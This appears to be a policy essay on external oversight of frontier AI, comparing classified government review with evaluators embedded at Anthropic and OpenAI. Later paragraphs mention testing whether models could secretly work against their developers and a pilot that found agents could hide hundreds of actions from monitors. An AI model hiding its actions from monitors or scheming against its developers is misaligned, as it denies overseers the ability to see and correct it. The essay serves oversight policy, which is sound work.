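In the classified review under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

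These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could still catch a technical error in the benchmark, but might be slower to tell their main customer that its threshold was wrong. Under the proposal, the review would also remain voluntary and cover only cyber abilities.

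### Private evaluators inside companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Under the terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), they cannot see customer data, legal advice or details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its conclusions without approval. Anthropic can insist on removing information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

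This most directly addresses the problem that tests before release miss, because the evaluators can see how a company trains and uses its models. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. Days later Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company attributed this to its expectations of future models, so METR's influence is uncertain, but neither government institute has published anything comparable.

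Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that big banks get whole teams. A more basic difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

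OpenAI's version is weaker. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are short and narrow. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developer. METR is examining one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to check OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that stay inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

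The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is fair for a pilot, but auditors often learn what to ask for through casual conversations.

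An earlier pilot at OpenAI showed the value and limits of this approach. In three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public received a summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI, so private evaluation can be as hard to check as government evaluation.

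Embedded evaluators cost taxpayers little. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, several times CAISSI's annual budget. But the same few organisations now assess several rival companies, and they hold secrets that make them targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR also has no authority to make a company fix what it finds. A government could supply that authority by requiring developers to admit evaluators on terms set in law. The law would specify which records evaluators may see and what they may publish, so that a company could not narrow the terms after an unwelcome report.
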